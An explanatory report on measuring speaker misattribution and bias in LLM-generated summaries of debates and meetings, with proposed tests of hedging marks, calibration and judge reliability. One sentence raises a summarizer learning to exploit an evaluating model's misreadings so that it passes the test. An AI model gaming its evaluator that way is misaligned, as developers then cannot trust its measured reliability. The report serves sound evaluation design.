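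The simplest method gave the model the whole debate at once. The second added the instruction "You must give equal attention to all speakers in your summary". In the other two, which were hierarchical, the model summarized small parts first and then combined them. In the one-level version, it summarized each speech under fixed headings and merged the results. The two-level version added a step before the merge, in which the model separately summarized all the issues, all the positions, all the arguments and all the proposals.

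The researchers fitted an equation that predicts a speaker's score from the method and the speaker's place in the debate. Its coefficients give these scores for the first, middle and last speakers:

| Method | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole debate | 0.50, 0.42, 0.40 | 0.46, 0.17, 0.22 | 0.14, 0.08, 0.19 |
| Whole debate, told to give equal attention | 0.32, 0.28, 0.24 | 0.41, 0.15, 0.19 | 0.11, 0.08, 0.16 |
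| Two-level | 0.44, 0.47, 0.41 | 0.38, 0.26, 0.28 | 0.15, 0.15, 0.13 |

When the models summarized the whole debate at once, Claude Sonnet 4 represented the first speakers far better than the other speakers. Phi-4 favored the last speakers, and both it and Gemma 3 left out many in the middle. GPT-5 represented speakers the most evenly.

Asking for equal attention had no significant effect on this pattern in any model, and GPT-5's scores dropped throughout the debate. The study doesn't establish why. A likely reason is that the instruction describes the desired result, but the model still has to find and weigh dozens of speeches in one long input. The instruction may also have led to more people being covered in a short summary, with less space for each, which would lower everyone's score.

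In the two-level method, the model handles each speech alone, so a speech in the middle gets the same treatment as the first. Scores became more even in all five models, although the first speakers lost some of their advantage in GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The one-level version was less reliable. In Phi-4 and Gemma 3, it mainly helped the last speakers, which made the summaries more uneven.

Speakers of languages other than English had lower scores, and hierarchical summarizing mostly didn't help. The researchers expected official translations to remove the gap, but it remained. They suggest that the translations lost information because the Parliament often translated through a third language. Part of the gap may also come from the scoring, which compared, for example, an Estonian speech with an English reconstruction, and relied on software that handles small languages less well.

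Speakers from left-of-center parties scored higher in the Claude models' summaries. Phi-4's summaries showed the same tendency, but only after hierarchical summarizing made them leave out fewer speakers.

A low score can mean that the summary left somebody out or that it misattributed their views. In the toy debate, omission scores 0.51 and misattribution 0.50. To separate them, Cunningham and colleagues split the score into recall, the share of a person's speech that reaches the summary under their name, and precision, the share of the material attributed to them that their speech supports. The party gap was mainly in recall, which means the summaries included more of what left-of-center speakers said. A developer who read the overall score as a rate of misattribution would have wrongly concluded that the summaries mainly distorted what the other speakers said.

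This method would also penalize a summarizer for honestly signaling uncertainty about who spoke. If a summary attributed an objection to "one of the Green members", the extraction step would find nothing under the name of the member who objected, and the score would count that member as omitted.

### A proposed test of the marks

Neither study measured whether summaries marked the names they were likely to get wrong. The following test is a proposal for doing so.

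The tester starts with meetings and documents where it is known who said what, and lists the important statements in each, such as commitments, decisions and accusations. For each statement, the tester records whether the summary includes it, whether the summary marks the attribution as doubtful, and which single name the system ranks as most likely. The system gives that name separately, where readers of the summary don't see it, so that the tester can compare "probably Ana", "Ana or Ben" and "one of the engineers" with a plain "Ana".

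Suppose a system includes 100 such statements and its most likely name is right for 80. It names 70 people outright and marks the other 30 attributions:

| | Name right | Name wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named outright | 66 | 4 | 70 |
| Marked as doubtful | 14 | 16 | 30 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

If the system had marked nothing, 20% of the names it stated outright to Dora would have been wrong. With the marks, 4 of the 70 names it states outright are wrong (5.7%). The system marked 16 of the 20 wrong names (80%) and needlessly marked 14 of the 80 correct ones (17.5%).

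These three figures belong together, because each is easy to improve at the expense of another. Simple baselines make this plain:

| System | Error among plain names | Errors marked | Right names marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always names | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Always hedges | No plain names | 100% | 100% |
| Marks 30 names at random | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| System in the example | 5.7% | 80% | 17.5% |

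If a summarizer hedges every name, it flags every error, but Dora still can't tell which names to check. Marking names at random doesn't change the error rate among the unmarked ones.

A harder baseline to beat would be a simple rule that adds "probably" whenever the diarization software's confidence in a speaker is below a threshold. If a specially trained summarizer does no better than this rule, the developer can use the rule and skip the special training.

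The tester must also count omissions. If the system had left out the 16 wrong attributions it marked, only 4 of the remaining 84 would have been wrong, an error rate below 5%. But Dora would have missed 16 statements that somebody really made.

A hundred attributions are also too few for a firm conclusion. With 4 errors in 70 names, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 14%, even if the errors were independent. They often aren't, because mixing up Ana's and Ben's voices can cause errors throughout a meeting. The tester should therefore use many meetings and estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole meetings rather than single attributions.

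### Scoring the confidence behind the marks

The division between marked and unmarked names depends on a threshold that the developer can change. If the system also records a confidence for each name, the tester can examine how good those numbers are before choosing one. Suppose the 100 attributions fall into four bands, and that all the names in a band have the same confidence:

| Confidence | Names | Right | Accuracy | Error if the system names this band and all higher ones |
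|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 50 | 48 | 96% | 4.0% |
| 0.80 | 20 | 18 | 90% | 5.7% |
| 0.60 | 18 | 10 | 56% | 13.6% |
| 0.40 | 12 | 4 | 33% | 20.0% |

The first four columns show calibration. The system is slightly too cautious in the second band and slightly overconfident in the last two. Its expected calibration error is 3.6 percentage points.

The last column gives the points on a curve of error against the share of names stated outright. The system in the example stops after the second band, at 70%. Continuing to 88% would more than double the error rate. Developers can use the curve to compare two summarizers fairly, because one that names only half of the speakers should have fewer errors than one that names nearly all of them. They can also choose different stopping points for different statements, accepting a higher error rate for passing remarks than for commitments.

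The Brier score combines both qualities in one number, and lower scores are better. For the 100 attributions, it is 0.111. A system that gave every name a confidence of 0.80 would score 0.16 despite perfect calibration, and one that gave every name a confidence of 1.00 would score 0.20.

These numbers describe the confidence stored in the data. To test the wording that readers see, the tester must also convert it to numbers. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) includes a prompt that makes a language model list a sentence's hedges, such as "probably" or "I am not too sure". Yeh and colleagues compiled a list of phrases and their perceived confidence levels, which could then supply a value for each hedge.

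This would need two changes for attribution. First, the extraction prompt covers only doubt about an answer as a whole, so the tester would have to add a question about what is in doubt. Second, "Ana or Ben" and "one of the engineers" contain no hedge, so the tester can ask a model for the probability a reader would assign to each participant being the speaker, as in the proposed training recipe. The tester should use a different model from the one in training, because otherwise a summarizer that had learned to exploit that model's misreadings would pass the test.

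### Inputs that separate good marks from bad ones

A single average would hide the most useful comparisons, so the test should report its results separately for several kinds of input.

When every speaker label is correct and the conversation is clear, a summarizer should give nearly all the names without hedging. If it hedges as often in these cases as in others, its hedging does not depend on the evidence.

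The tester also corrupts the speaker labels by swapping or merging speakers in the same transcripts. Some of these changes should leave a sign, such as a low confidence tag, and others should leave none. The summarizer should mark the changes that leave a sign. It can't be expected to find the others, but they show how much wrong labels can distort even a perfect summarizer's output.

Real diarization errors are messier than random swaps. He et al. give an example from an AMI meeting in which speech recognition merged several turns into one segment, so that one participant appears to ask whether embossing a logo will cost money and then reply, "yeah yeah that's a good idea". A careful reader would suspect that two people were speaking. The test should include errors like this from the diarization system left out of training.

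When text is ambiguous, such as a transcript without speaker labels or a forwarded email without sender lines, it may be impossible to tell who said what. The tester may know from the original that Ben spoke, but a summarizer that names him without hedging has only guessed correctly. It is fairer to compare the summarizer's confidence with the answers of ten people who read the same text. If six choose Ana and four choose Ben, a confidence of 0.95 in either is too high.

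**Nested documents** need a separate check for each level. In the email about the outage, the levels are the manager's message, the vendor's accusation and the hosting provider's report.

Porada and colleagues' simulated organizations would be a convenient source of clean and corrupted cases. They include 570 hours of meetings, along with emails and slides, and the correct owner of every task is known. When people compared short excerpts with real transcripts, they identified the artificial one only 56% of the time. The audio is less realistic, with synthetic voices and limited overlap, so it can't replace recordings of real rooms.

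Their results also show that the tester needs a fixed rule for matching names. One system assigned a task to "Bevan" when it had only the audio, to "Devin" when it had the records of earlier meetings, and correctly to Devon Ashby only when it had the full set of documents. The researchers gave one system partial credit for similar names and required an exact match from the other, so the two systems' scores are not directly comparable.

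Labels also have to stay attached to the same people. Before generating their summaries, Cornell and colleagues matched labels to speakers in the most favorable way for each recording. That is reasonable for anonymous labels like "speaker 1", but it would hide swapped names. Vispute and colleagues instead require one fixed match between labels and people across all the recordings. A test of a notetaker that answers questions about last month's meetings should also require a fixed match.

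### Errors by the judging model

People can't check every summary by hand, so a language model will probably do much of the scoring. How well it detects misattribution depends heavily on how the errors arose.

Khairy and colleagues at Microsoft built a model to judge answers about meetings, using a detailed scoring guide and examples. To test it, they had GPT-5.2 insert one factual error into each of 239 good answers. In 95 of these, the error was a swapped speaker, and the judge, also based on GPT-5.2, detected 93 of them. Ramnath and colleagues instead tested judges on naturally occurring errors, and even those using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of only about 70% on single sentences.

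The two tests differ in more than the origin of the errors, since one used short answers to specific questions and the other used whole summaries. The detection rate for swapped speakers also doesn't account for false alarms. But an inserted swap is designed to contradict a clear passage in the transcript, whereas natural mistakes tend to occur where the conversation is confusing, which makes them harder for the judge to catch too. A developer who validates a judge only on inserted errors will probably trust it too much.

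False alarms distort the measured error rate most when errors are rare. Suppose a judge detects 70% of wrong names but also flags 30% of right ones. It would flag 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 80 = 38 of the 100 attributions in the example, and 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 66 = 22.6 of the 70 plain names, or 32%. The real drop in errors from 20% to 5.7% would look like a drop from 38% to 32%, and the developer might well abandon a system that works.

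If the judge's own error rates are known, a formula can correct for them:

true error rate = (flagged share − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

For the plain names, this gives (0.323 − 0.30) ÷ (0.70 − 0.30), or about 5.7%. But the result is sensitive to the false alarm rate. If the tester put that rate at 28% instead of 30%, the formula would give about 10%.

It is better to ask the judge only to find each promise in the summary and report which name, if any, the summary attaches to it. The tester already knows who made each promise, so the judge doesn't need to work that out from the transcript. Ordinary software can then compare the reported name with the right one. In the Parliament study, annotators found that extraction was 96% accurate, which suggests that models do this kind of task well. People should still check a random sample of the results, with extra cases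 from the plain names, where a few mistakes change the error rate most.

The judge should also record other ways that a summary drops a speaker's uncertainty. Khairy and colleagues searched for questions that meeting assistants answered badly and sorted the 1,049 failures they found. Misattribution accounted for 16%. The largest group, at 27%, turned vague or incomplete remarks into definite claims, and another 13% presented a tentative discussion as a decision. Because Khairy and colleagues deliberately looked for failures, these shares don't show how often each kind occurs in ordinary use. They do suggest that a summary could name Ben correctly and still turn his "maybe Friday" into a promise.

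### A study with readers

Even perfect results on this test would not show what readers take the signals to mean. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites research in which models' hedges did not match either their actual certainty or what people expected the words to mean. Automatic scores can't measure readers' understanding reliably. *Information Satisfaction* (2026) found that measures of summary quality changed far more in response to superficial damage than to changes in the summary's intended audience. Dora and a customer need different things from the same sentence, but most scores would rate it about the same for both.

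A reader study could give people summaries of the same meetings in one of three versions: without marks, with the system's marks, or with the same number of marks moved to random names. If people do as well with the random marks as with the system's marks, the benefit comes from a general reminder to be careful rather than from the marks' position.

After reading, participants would say who made each commitment and how sure they were, then decide what to do next, such as whom to message about the security review. The researchers would count how often people contacted the right person, acted on a wrong name, or spent time checking a name that was right. They would also use these counts to replace the invented penalties for a wrong name, a vague name and a needless mark with measured values.

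Half of the participants should be people who attended the meeting or watched a recording, because someone who heard Ben's voice can use "probably Ana" differently from someone who didn't. Some participants should also write a short message about the meeting to a colleague, to show whether they keep the word "probably". The study should run for several weeks, since people may read the first few marks carefully but stop noticing them by the twentieth summary.
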